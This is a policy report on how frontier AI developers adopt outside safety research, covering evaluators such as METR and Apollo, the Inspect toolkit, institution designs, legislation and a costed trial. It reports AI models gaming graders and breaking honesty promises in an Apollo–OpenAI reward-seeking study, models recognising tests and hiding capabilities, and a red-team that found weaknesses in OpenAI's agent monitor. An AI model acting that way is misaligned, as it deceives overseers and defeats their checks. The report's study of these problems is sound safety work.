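METR, which takes donations, has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon on trial risk assessments. According to METR, these companies have given it model access and free tokens, the units of text by which developers charge for use. It also helps the British institute and the EU's AI Office. In its plans for 2026, METR (2025) said it would study what models can do, how risky they are and how well automated monitoring works. It intended each line of work to feed into companies' risk management.

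METR has one result much like the American centre's. With Redwood Research, another non-profit, it spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in the system OpenAI uses to monitor its AI agents, and found some. OpenAI says it has patched the weaknesses that affected the working system, but METR has not verified the patches, according to Bot Mutiny. Before starting such an exercise, an evaluator could ask for the right to check any patches afterwards, which would take far less time than the exercise itself.

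Apollo Research, a London group, tests models for deception and similar behaviour, sometimes on models that only the developer has.

The developers also have a joint body, the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023 to develop and share safety practices. Later that year they and several charities announced an AI Safety Fund of more than $10 million for independent researchers. Like members of a Manufacturing USA institute, the forum's members pay for work on problems they share. The forum is well placed to spread a technique that all its members want, but it would have more difficulty getting a member to adopt one that the member thought too expensive.

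### Inspect: from one institute's software to a common tool

Testing a frontier model takes a lot of software. A model that writes and runs code needs a sealed-off computer to do so, and researchers need a record of every attempt so they can find out why it failed. In May 2024 the AI Security Institute released Inspect, the toolkit it uses for many of its own tests, for anyone to use and modify. OpenUK's *Case Study* (2024) describes Inspect's main purpose as giving researchers, safety organisations, governments and frontier developers a technical basis for working together.

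The AI Security Institute then added a collection of ready-made tests, which it said included most of the benchmarks developers commonly reported. A researcher could now run a familiar test without rebuilding it, and two groups testing the same model could be more confident that they had measured the same thing. The collection has since grown to more than 200 tests.

The AI Security Institute's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook* describes who has adopted Inspect, the institute's testing software. Apollo tried Inspect for three months, then dropped its own testing framework because Inspect had features that would have taken Apollo months to build. Apollo now builds all its new tests on Inspect. METR built its cloud testing platform on Inspect and contributes improvements to it. Other governments' institutes also use Inspect, and more than 240 people have contributed to its code.

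This is good evidence that evaluators have adopted Inspect. Apollo gave up software it had already paid to develop, which is stronger evidence than many downloads would be. But the institute's account doesn't list any frontier developers among the users. Some may well use Inspect, since they can download it without telling anyone.

Inspect can also influence a developer whose own engineers never use it. METR calls the toolkit central to its evaluations, and developers have invited METR to assess their risks. If a developer delayed a release because of a worrying score from a test METR ran on Inspect, the software would have contributed to that decision. To confirm such a link, an outsider would need to know which results the developer received before the decision and what it would have done without them. The announcement documents only the first step, from the institute to other evaluators.

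Inspect spread partly because it solved a problem that every evaluator had. Like a better toxicity test for drugs, it was useful to many organisations, and a public body paid for it. Using it also required no change to anyone's models. Adopting a technique that alters training is much harder, because the developer has to accept the computing cost and the risk that the model will get worse at other tasks.

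### Reward-seeking: testing an idea on OpenAI's models

Developers train models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task, an automated grader scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A model can learn to pursue whatever it believes the grader rewards instead of what its developers intend. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model behaves the same as one that pursues what its developers intend whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

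Simply telling a model that the grader and its developers disagree doesn't work well. GPT-5.5, a later OpenAI model, treated such a contrast as a test and wrote the code that users would prefer. The researchers, from Apollo and OpenAI, therefore changed what models believed before testing them:

1. They made two copies of the same model.
2. They trained one copy on invented documents describing a grader that rewards finishing the task, while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The documents for the other copy reversed these preferences.
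3. They gave both copies a coding task that the model could complete only by breaking a promise to be honest.
4. They compared how often each copy broke the promise.

A model that follows its developers should break the promise more often when it believes they care most about finishing the task, while a reward-seeking model should do so more often when it believes the grader cares most about finishing it. The researchers applied the method to two saved versions of OpenAI's o3, from early and late in the same training run.

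| Version of o3 | Broke the promise: grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise: grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version was much more sensitive to what it believed the grader wanted. Across 14 coding tests, the models also sided with the grader more as training progressed, though the trend was stronger on some tests than others. The run included no safety training, so these figures do not describe the o3 that OpenAI released.

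The project went further than much outside research can because the researchers could test their method on a frontier developer's own models at different points in training, which would have been impossible with the released model alone. The team also tested gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI lets anyone download. Versions trained to cheat for reward shifted towards the grader's preference by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for the original. Other researchers can try to repeat the gpt-oss-120b tests without OpenAI's help.

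Adopting the method would require OpenAI to measure each new model this way, perhaps several times during training, and to decide in advance what result would make it change course. The experiment shows that such checks are possible, and some of OpenAI's staff now know how to run them. But this was still a trial, conducted jointly on one old training run. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, and the paper appeared fifteen months later, after the company had released several newer models.

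The method also gives a developer no way to fix the problem it detects. Højmark and colleagues explain that training on more varied tasks may not remove reward-seeking, because a model that correctly guesses what each grader wants will still score well. OpenAI could therefore run the test on every model and still have no reliable response to a bad result except training less or delaying the release.

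Developers sometimes change their training for safety reasons. According to Cotra, both OpenAI and Anthropic had reported slowing reinforcement learning to improve safety by September 2026. Both did so after a series of incidents in which models misbehaved, so the slowdown is not evidence that either company had adopted this measurement.

### What METR could see at Anthropic

METR's access to Anthropic grew considerably in a year. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR read redacted and unredacted drafts of the company's own assessment. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including unedited records of the models' reasoning. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risks of automating AI research and found that it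 did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a survey that was too small and poorly framed to provide much evidence about overall risk.

METR then spent 12 August to 29 October 2026 examining how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Its staff at the company amounted to about two and a half full-time people, or roughly half a person-year of work in total. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that they saw scores for unreleased models but did not ask to try those models and were not given the chance.

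Anthropic formally widened METR's access during that period. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team. Six METR employees received company equipment and desks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic also works with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators, and says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess.

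METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. Its main benchmark analysis gave 1.9, and other reasonable analysis choices gave 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. If the twofold estimate is right, a safety technique that takes a year to reach regular use will arrive after models have made what used to be two years of progress. Someone would also have to retest the technique more often to know whether it still works.

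METR could compare the public and private versions of Anthropic's risk report only because it had access to both. In the public version, released in August, Anthropic said that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two, and it considered a higher figure plausible. According to Brinsa, METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied 1.97 and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but METR thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

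METR could publish its conclusions but much less of its evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. The redacted material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR had the right to disclose that evidence was redacted and whether its findings depended on that evidence, so readers know where they have to trust METR's judgment.

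The February and March exercise, by contrast, had no important redactions beyond those the report noted. The difference may come from the questions METR asked. Evidence that a model misbehaves can embarrass a developer but is of limited use to its rivals, whereas evidence about what speeds up research could help them catch up. This is a problem for anyone who wants to improve how models are trained, because the details needed to show whether a new safety technique works in training may also reveal how the developer trains its models.

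According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic also dropped a planned check before METR had reached a conclusion. The check would have examined how the company divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable, and could have shown whether it had set aside enough to test and maintain safety techniques.

Britain's Parliament has since asked for the full assessment. White (2026), who heads Anthropic in the UK and Ireland, refused on the company's behalf on 4 December in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, but accepted that the redactions make it hard for others to verify METR's work. Byrne (2026), who chairs the House of Commons business committee, replied the same day in a letter of the same title. Byrne asked for a confidential copy by 11 December, arguing that commercial sensitivity is a reason not to publish the material but does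 not prevent the company from showing it to a committee in private.

METR accepted free tokens from Anthropic for the assessment but no payment. It still needs developers' permission to do this work, and it acknowledges that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

METR's assessment also mostly carried information out of the company. Bringing a technique into the company requires people who can run experiments on the developer's models and persuade its engineers to change their code. Data and interviews would help these people choose which technique to try, but the people would also need computing time and a team at the developer willing to work with them.

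### How to measure adoption

Nobody can calculate an adoption rate from published cases like these, because developers have little reason to announce that they tried an outside group's technique and found it useless. Citations are a poor substitute, since a developer's researchers may cite a technique that its training team doesn't use, or use one without citing it.

A better study would start with the research, as Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues did when they followed promising discoveries for two decades. An evaluator could select 100 techniques published in one year by people outside the developers, then ask each developer how far it had taken each one. Suppose one company gave these answers:

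| Stage | Techniques |
|---|---|
| Published | 100 |
| Tried on a frontier model | 30 |
| Used in training, testing or a release decision | 8 |
| Still in use a year later | 5 |

The company would have adopted and kept 5%, but the evaluator could not tell from that figure alone what to fix. The company never tried 70 of the techniques, perhaps because nobody had time or because the published results were weak. It rejected another 22 after a trial, some of them rightly. The evaluator should record the reason in each case, because giving outside researchers more access would help with a technique that nobody had time to test but not with one that makes models worse at their work.

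Developers might count a single experiment as regular use, so someone would need to check a sample of the answers against training code and release records. An evaluator with access like METR's could do this. Developers would have less reason to redact the results, because counts of techniques at each stage reveal little about how a company builds its models.

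## Would a dedicated institution help AI safety research reach developers?

A translational institution for AI safety would serve only about five developers, and they do much of the research themselves. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* lists teams at Google DeepMind alone that work on overseeing models, interpretability (finding out what happens inside them), risk assessment and loss of control. NCATS also deals with companies that have strong research departments, but when one company drops a drug, another may want it. If all five AI developers turn down a safety technique, almost no one else could use it. A founder therefore needs to find out why developers don't use outside techniques before deciding whether to build an institution and what kind.

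### What keeps techniques out of use

Outside researchers often can't work on the models that matter. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that access is at the developer's discretion, and that many groups can only send a model questions and read its answers. Outsiders who test a model before its release rarely get access more than a few weeks ahead. A thorough test may need a version without safeguards, permission to retrain the model, or details of how the company trained it. Companies also have more capable models in-house than the public can use, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

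Developers may want outside groups to have good security before sharing such models with them. Researchers from Britain's AI Security Institute and the research group Timaeus are setting up a non-profit called Resolution, which expects this security to be expensive. Attackers have targeted outside groups such as METR, which reported two security incidents in 2026. They stole a key to public models and later probed METR's systems, though METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive.

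Even an award of access may not lead to any research. Lavinda's *After the Award* (2026) examined ten programs that offer academics frontier models or computing power. Seven reported no measure of use or results, and six did not say how long access would last. Lavinda also followed her own award of 25 seats for a research team at an American university that required approval even for free AI tools. Eighteen days after she asked for approval, the university had sent only an automatic receipt. A program that counts awards would have recorded this one as a success, though one case can't show how common such delays are.

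Computing power is a severe obstacle for some techniques and a minor one for others. Developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* projects that the largest training runs will cost more than $1 billion by 2027 if costs keep growing about 3.5-fold a year, as they have recently. No university can repeat such a run to learn whether a different training method would have produced a safer model. But researchers can take a finished model and test a cheating-detection program on it for a tiny fraction of the cost of training.

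Developers may also reject a technique because it slows a model down or makes it worse at work that customers pay for. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a meeting on openness and AI safety, says that developers typically favour narrow fixes that don't change the structure of their development process. This fits the idea that such drawbacks matter, but it is a general impression, not a count of techniques that developers rejected because of them.

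The evidence on secrecy is mostly testimony. *On closed-door AI safety research*, an essay by a participant in the MATS training program, draws on multiple accounts of frontier developers keeping some safety research internal. The writer is confident that this happens but much less sure why, and accepts that the reasons may be harmless. Secrecy wastes effort whatever the reason, because an outside group can spend a year on a problem that a developer has already solved.

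Some techniques that work go unused because developers have too little reason to adopt them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), which had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, concluded that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, but that better methods would not be enough without stronger incentives and accountability. The essay *Technical AI Safety Research Plausibly Increases P(doom) Absent Vastly More Advocacy* suggests that when incentives are weak, translation could even raise the probability of an AI catastrophe, or "P(doom)". It argues that cautious companies adopt outside safety research because their leaders care about it, while reckless ones may reject even convincing results for financial reasons, though it concedes that every company may adopt at least a little.

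Other techniques aren't ready. Navaie (2026) found in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* that almost no institutions routinely verify alignment results independently, so a developer who reads a promising paper can't easily tell whether the finding will hold up. Resolution's founders say that none of the existing non-profits working on alignment theory has yet changed how deep learning works at frontier scale, but they have an interest in making this claim because they are raising money to do that work themselves.

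Finally, results go out of date as models change, so a test that exposed bad behaviour in one model can give false reassurance about the next. Bengio and colleagues warn that a model may recognise that it is being tested and hide what it can do, which already makes safety testing harder in practice.

The main obstacle varies with the problem. Bengio and colleagues consider the science of keeping child abuse images out of AI systems comparatively mature, and think progress now depends on standards, adoption and safeguards that users can't remove. They call for new methods to control models that undermine their own oversight. An institution that brings finished techniques to developers could help with the child abuse problem now, but it would have far fewer techniques to offer for the control problem.

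### Matching the five forms to the obstacles

| Form | What it would be in AI safety | Obstacles it could reduce | Obstacles it would leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public development team | Engineers who test techniques at scale | Computing power, unready techniques, expiry | Access, weak incentives |
| Centre inside the user | A publicly paid group working at a developer | Access, some secrecy | Weak incentives |
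| Contract institute | An institute that developers help to pay for | Unready techniques, cost to the developer | Secrecy between rivals |
| Shared facility | Secure computers open to many research groups | Computing power, the security part of access | Cost to the developer, weak incentives |
| University hubs | Research groups that check one another's results | Unready techniques | Access, weak incentives |

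None of the five gives developers a strong new reason to adopt a technique they don't want. This matters less for techniques they would welcome if someone else did the testing.

### A public team that tests techniques at scale

A public team could take techniques from published papers, rebuild them to work on large models and report the results, including the failures. It could also repeat its tests on each new generation of models to find out which techniques still work.

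NCATS's drug projects also need a company that wants the result. A company took on Kebilidi, but MMA-101 may not attract one. In AI safety, a developer that is short of engineers may gladly adopt a technique that someone else has shown to work. A developer that objects to the running cost will still object after a successful test, although it can no longer call the technique unproven.

The team would also compete with the developers' own researchers, who can try an idea on an unreleased model without asking anyone outside the company. The team should therefore choose techniques that no developer plans to test, which would require developers to share their plans with it in confidence.

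Resolution is the closest published plan to a large new institution of this kind, though it would mostly do its own research. Its founders include Geoffrey Irving, the AI Security Institute's chief scientist, and Daniel Murfet, head of research at Timaeus. The founders want to raise $100–150 million at first and employ 40 to 80 people within two years, with a large office in Berkeley. They plan to pursue several theoretical and experimental approaches at once, each under a director with considerable autonomy, and to use AI to automate much of the work. They argue that one large organisation can spread the cost of security and engineers across many projects, but admit they may worsen the shortage of experienced researchers by recruiting people other new groups need.

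Other proposals concern science in general. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, has published a plan for the US government to fund focused research organisations. These would be stand-alone teams, run like start-ups, each pursuing one well-defined goal that needs scale and coordination but offers no immediate profit. They would answer to their funder instead of shareholders. The federation and Convergent Research also keep a database of vetted proposals for such teams. Sam Rodriques, who co-founded the private laboratory FutureHouse, told the federation that focused research organisations are only one kind of independent laboratory, and that others are more exploratory. He praised a related proposal for "X-Labs" from the think tank IFP.

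The US National Science Foundation plans a similar pilot called Tech Labs, worth $10–50 million a year. The Federation of American Scientists' *Team Science needs Teamwork* describes it as the first mainly federally funded version of the idea and lists AI among the possible subjects. A focused team would be well suited to building a defined product, such as a set of tests for reward-seeking, but less suited to retesting old techniques, because that work never ends.

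### A group inside a developer

A publicly funded group working at a developer would have access that outsiders lack. Its engineers could see which problems the training team was struggling with and adapt techniques to the company's code.

In Britain's hospital centres, urgent work on the wards can take up research staff's time, and a safety engineer could similarly spend the month before a release fixing urgent problems. NIHR can respond by moving its funding to another hospital, because many compete for it. But losing a $5 million award would matter little to a developer with more than $500 million in revenue, so the funder would have almost no influence over it.

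Confidentiality would confine the benefit to one company. Engineers who learned how to make a technique work at OpenAI could not freely explain it at Anthropic. The funder could negotiate the right to publish a general description of each technique the group installs, without details of the developer's training methods.

The closest existing arrangement is the embedded evaluator, the role METR's team has at Anthropic. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, wants the law to require such evaluators at frontier developers. But their job is to judge the company's work. If they also installed safety techniques, they would soon be judging their own work, so a founder of a dedicated institution should assign the two jobs to separate groups.

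Resolution's founders considered joining an AI company but decided against it, partly because they want to be free to speak out if alignment turns out to be harder than people hope. They also believe safety research inside the companies has narrowed to too few approaches, most of them purely experimental, and that researchers who arrive with other plans get pulled into urgent work. A group inside a developer is therefore better at adapting techniques that are nearly ready than at producing unusual ones.

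### An institute that developers help to pay for

Companies are more likely to use research on problems they chose and helped pay for. But Fraunhofer's institutes sell to many industries, whereas an AI safety institute would have about five possible clients, all of them rivals. Suppose five developers paid equal shares of a third of the institute's $30 million budget. If one left, the institute would lose only $2 million, or 7% of its income, but it might lose its only contact with the engineers who train that company's models.

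A developer's payment would be weak evidence that it intended to use the results. A small manufacturer that spends €100,000 at Fraunhofer expects useful work in return, but a frontier developer can spend $2 million for its reputation. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* announced $7.5 million for the Alignment Project, the grant program that the British institute launched. OpenAI's stated reason was that no single organisation can ensure that advanced AI is safe. The grant supports independent research and does not oblige OpenAI to adopt any of it.

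The institute should ask AI developers to lend engineers rather than just give money. Members of Manufacturing USA institutes find it easier to lend an idle machine than to pay cash, but AI developers can spare cash more easily than engineers. A company that lends two of its training engineers for three months probably wants the result. The contract should also let the institute offer every technique to the other developers, as Fraunhofer reserves the right to reuse what it learns.

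### Shared facilities and university hubs

A secure computing facility could serve dozens of groups that each need a large model for only a few weeks a year. But no facility could make a developer hand over its models, just as EATRIS can't make an institute accept an outside project.

A dedicated institution could start without developers, because anyone can download and retrain an open-weight model. Bengio and colleagues estimate that the best of these models are 3 to 12 months behind the frontier, depending on the ability. That is close enough for a first test of many techniques, although a developer would still have to check the results on its own model.

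If developers do join, the agreement should specify what they will provide. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) proposes a vocabulary that covers how evaluators can use the model, what information they get about it and how long they have. It also proposes access levels that match the requirements of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The facility should then track how many awards lead to any use, how long the first use takes and whether use continues, as Lavinda recommends.

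The case for university hubs is the weakest. The CTSA program needed hubs across the country because patients live all over it, but AI safety researchers can run the same model in any city, so sixty hubs would mostly duplicate one another. A few research groups could usefully repeat important experiments, which would address the lack of verification that Navaie found, but a small grant program could pay for that without a new institution.

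### Hiring, open tools and legal duties

A developer that wants outside ideas can hire the people who have them, which also gets around restrictions on access. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, adds that competition for staff spreads good practices between companies. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he reports that those companies then almost always become more interested in the practice. He has an obvious interest in this account. Hiring has drawbacks too, since it removes researchers from the groups that check developers' work, and it doesn't help a technique reach developers if its inventor would rather stay at a university.

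Open tools cost less than any of these institutions. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* argues for more openness, including better tracking of the parts that make up an AI system and more research led by outsiders. Inspect, for example, spread among evaluators as an open tool. But an open tool reaches a developer only if someone there has the time and a reason to try it.

Legal duties can give developers a reason to adopt safety research. In November 2026, Amodei proposed legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that builds its own successors, and control over the overall pace of development. Under his proposal, the government could block training or release, and a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us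 plainly*). Outsiders could use the wait to try safety techniques on the new model while its developer still had time to apply them to the next one.

David Sacks, co-chair of the president's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture", here meaning rules that large companies can afford and start-ups can't. The argument has some force because the cost of an audit doesn't shrink with the company. A $2 million audit would take 0.4% of revenue at a company that earns $500 million and 20% at one that earns $10 million. Sacks was especially worried about the many small custom models that businesses use. VandeHei and Allen point out that safety advocates worry about small models too, since users can download some of them and remove the safeguards.

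Other critics object to the industry's influence over its own rules. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition can make AI more dangerous, but doubts that the industry should police itself and notes that Anthropic was leading the race it wanted to slow. Voluntary rules leave the companies in charge. In September 2026, six AI companies signed an accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up its terms as an instruction to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves". By early December, Congress had passed no new law.

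Illinois has gone further with its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, the first American law to require large developers to undergo an independent audit every year. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The audit requirement applies to frontier developers that earned more than $500 million in the previous year, as Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) explains, so it does not cover the start-ups in Sacks's argument. Audits begin on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies if that is later. The law also sets rules on auditors' competence and conflicts of interest and on publishing their reports, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Auditors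 must have access to all the material they need and must respect the developer's security and confidentiality rules, according to DLA Piper (2026).

These compliance audits can show that a developer broke the law, for example by not publishing a safety framework, but they are unlikely to make it adopt a technique that its framework doesn't mention. But a law that required particular techniques could keep them in use long after they were no longer suited to current models.

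It is also unclear who should do the checking. DLA Piper reports that a draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, would have the government license private organisations for developers to hire as auditors, and that Virginia has told its officials to study the idea. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* also favours independent evaluators, with governments and industry ensuring they have money and access. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that, with roughly five developers to assess, a government team could be faster than a new private market. But under the framework it reviews, a developer could release its model if the government's evaluation missed a deadline, so the rule would depend on the agency having enough staff to finish on time.

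A legal duty and a translational institution could therefore help each other, as the NIH's rule on shared ethics review and the SMART IRB platform did. A law could require developers to show that they have dealt with a known risk, and a public team could publish current evidence on which techniques deal with it. Small companies could use the team's results instead of paying for their own tests, which would partly answer Sacks's complaint about fixed costs.

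### One design in numbers

Suppose a funder combines a public testing team with a small secure facility. The budget below comes from the middle of the range for the Tech Labs pilot, and the other four figures are guesses.

| Assumption | Value |
|---|---|
| Yearly budget | $30 million |
| Permanent staff, offices and security | $10 million |
| Testing one technique at scale on an existing model | $2 million |
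| Share of tested techniques that a developer adopts | 30% |
| Share of those adoptions that would have happened anyway | 40% |

The budget pays for (30 − 10) ÷ 2, or 10, tests a year. Developers adopt three of the techniques, but they would have adopted 1.2 of them without the institution. The institution therefore adds 1.8 adoptions a year, at $16.7 million each.

The next table makes each guess worse by a factor of two while leaving the others alone.

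| Change | Additional adoptions a year | Cost of each |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8 | $16.7 million |
| Permanent costs double to $20 million | 0.9 | $33.3 million |
| A test costs $4 million | 0.9 | $33.3 million |
| Developers adopt 15% | 0.9 | $33.3 million |
| 80% of adoptions would have happened anyway | 0.6 | $50 million |

The result depends most on what share of adoptions would have happened anyway, and a funder is less likely to notice a problem with this figure than with any other. If developers adopted nothing, everyone would know within two years. But if the team tested only techniques that developers were already eager to use, in order to build a good record, developers might adopt 60% of them, and 90% of those adoptions would have happened anyway. The institution could then report twice as many adoptions as before, while the number it actually caused fell from 1.8 a year to 0.6.

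The funder should compare the cost with that of hiring safety engineers at AI developers. At an assumed $500,000 a year each, $16.7 million would pay for 33 engineers for a year. If they brought two additional techniques into use in that year, hiring would be the better investment.

Costs also rise because techniques expire. If each adopted technique needs a $500,000 retest every year, retesting a dozen will cost $6 million a year, as much as three new tests. A technique that lasts only one year must also be worth $16.7 million in that year to repay its cost, whereas one that lasts four years has longer to do so.

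The institution's $30 million budget would cover only 3% of a $1 billion training run, so only developers can test techniques that have to be in place from the start of training.

### A two-year trial

A funder could find out much of this for about $62 million, less than the $71 million or so in commitments that METR says it raised in six months of 2026. The trial would work as follows:

1. In the first six months, the institution signs agreements with at least two developers. They provide access to current models and let an evaluator check, in confidence, which outside techniques they have tried. Reviewers meanwhile choose 60 techniques that look good enough to test.
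2. A lottery divides the techniques into three groups of 20. One group gets a full test at scale. In another, the original researchers get $100,000 per technique to turn their code into well-documented software. The rest get nothing.
3. The institution runs its 20 tests over the next twelve months, using both years' testing money, and publishes every result.
4. The evaluator follows each tested technique for six months after its result, and techniques in the other groups over the same months. She records whether a developer's own staff tried the technique on a current model, whether they now use it regularly, and why they rejected it if they did.

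Two years is too short to measure adoption properly. On the assumptions above, developers would adopt 30% of the tested techniques and 12% of the others, and detecting that difference would take about 76 techniques in each group. The trial should therefore be judged on whether developers try the techniques. If they would normally try 30% and a full test raises this to 70%, the formula from the kidney trial gives:

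n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.3) ÷ (0.7 − 0.3)² ≈ 21

Twenty techniques in each group is almost enough for an effect of that size. The comparison could still overstate the institution's effect, because a developer's engineers have limited time and may neglect the other techniques while they try the tested ones. The evaluator should also count how many outside techniques each company tried in the year before the trial, to see whether the total has risen.

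The funder should publish in advance the results that would end the project:

- Fewer than two developers have signed by month six. The institution can't get the access it needs, and the funder has spent about $5 million finding out.
- At least eight of the first ten techniques fail at scale. Too few are ready, and the money should go to research and to checking published results.
- Developers agree that most of the tested techniques work but reject them because of their cost. More tests won't change that, though a legal duty might.
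- Developers try the fully tested techniques no more often than those that got software grants. Twenty such grants cost as much as one full test, so the funder should switch to grants.
- The fully tested group leads the group that got nothing by less than 20 percentage points. If the true effect were 40 points, so small a lead would appear less than one time in ten.

If the trial produces none of these results, the funder should continue it until it can measure adoption itself. That would take another 56 tests, for a total of 76. At $50 million a year, the institution could run 20 tests a year and finish in about three years, if the lottery continues.
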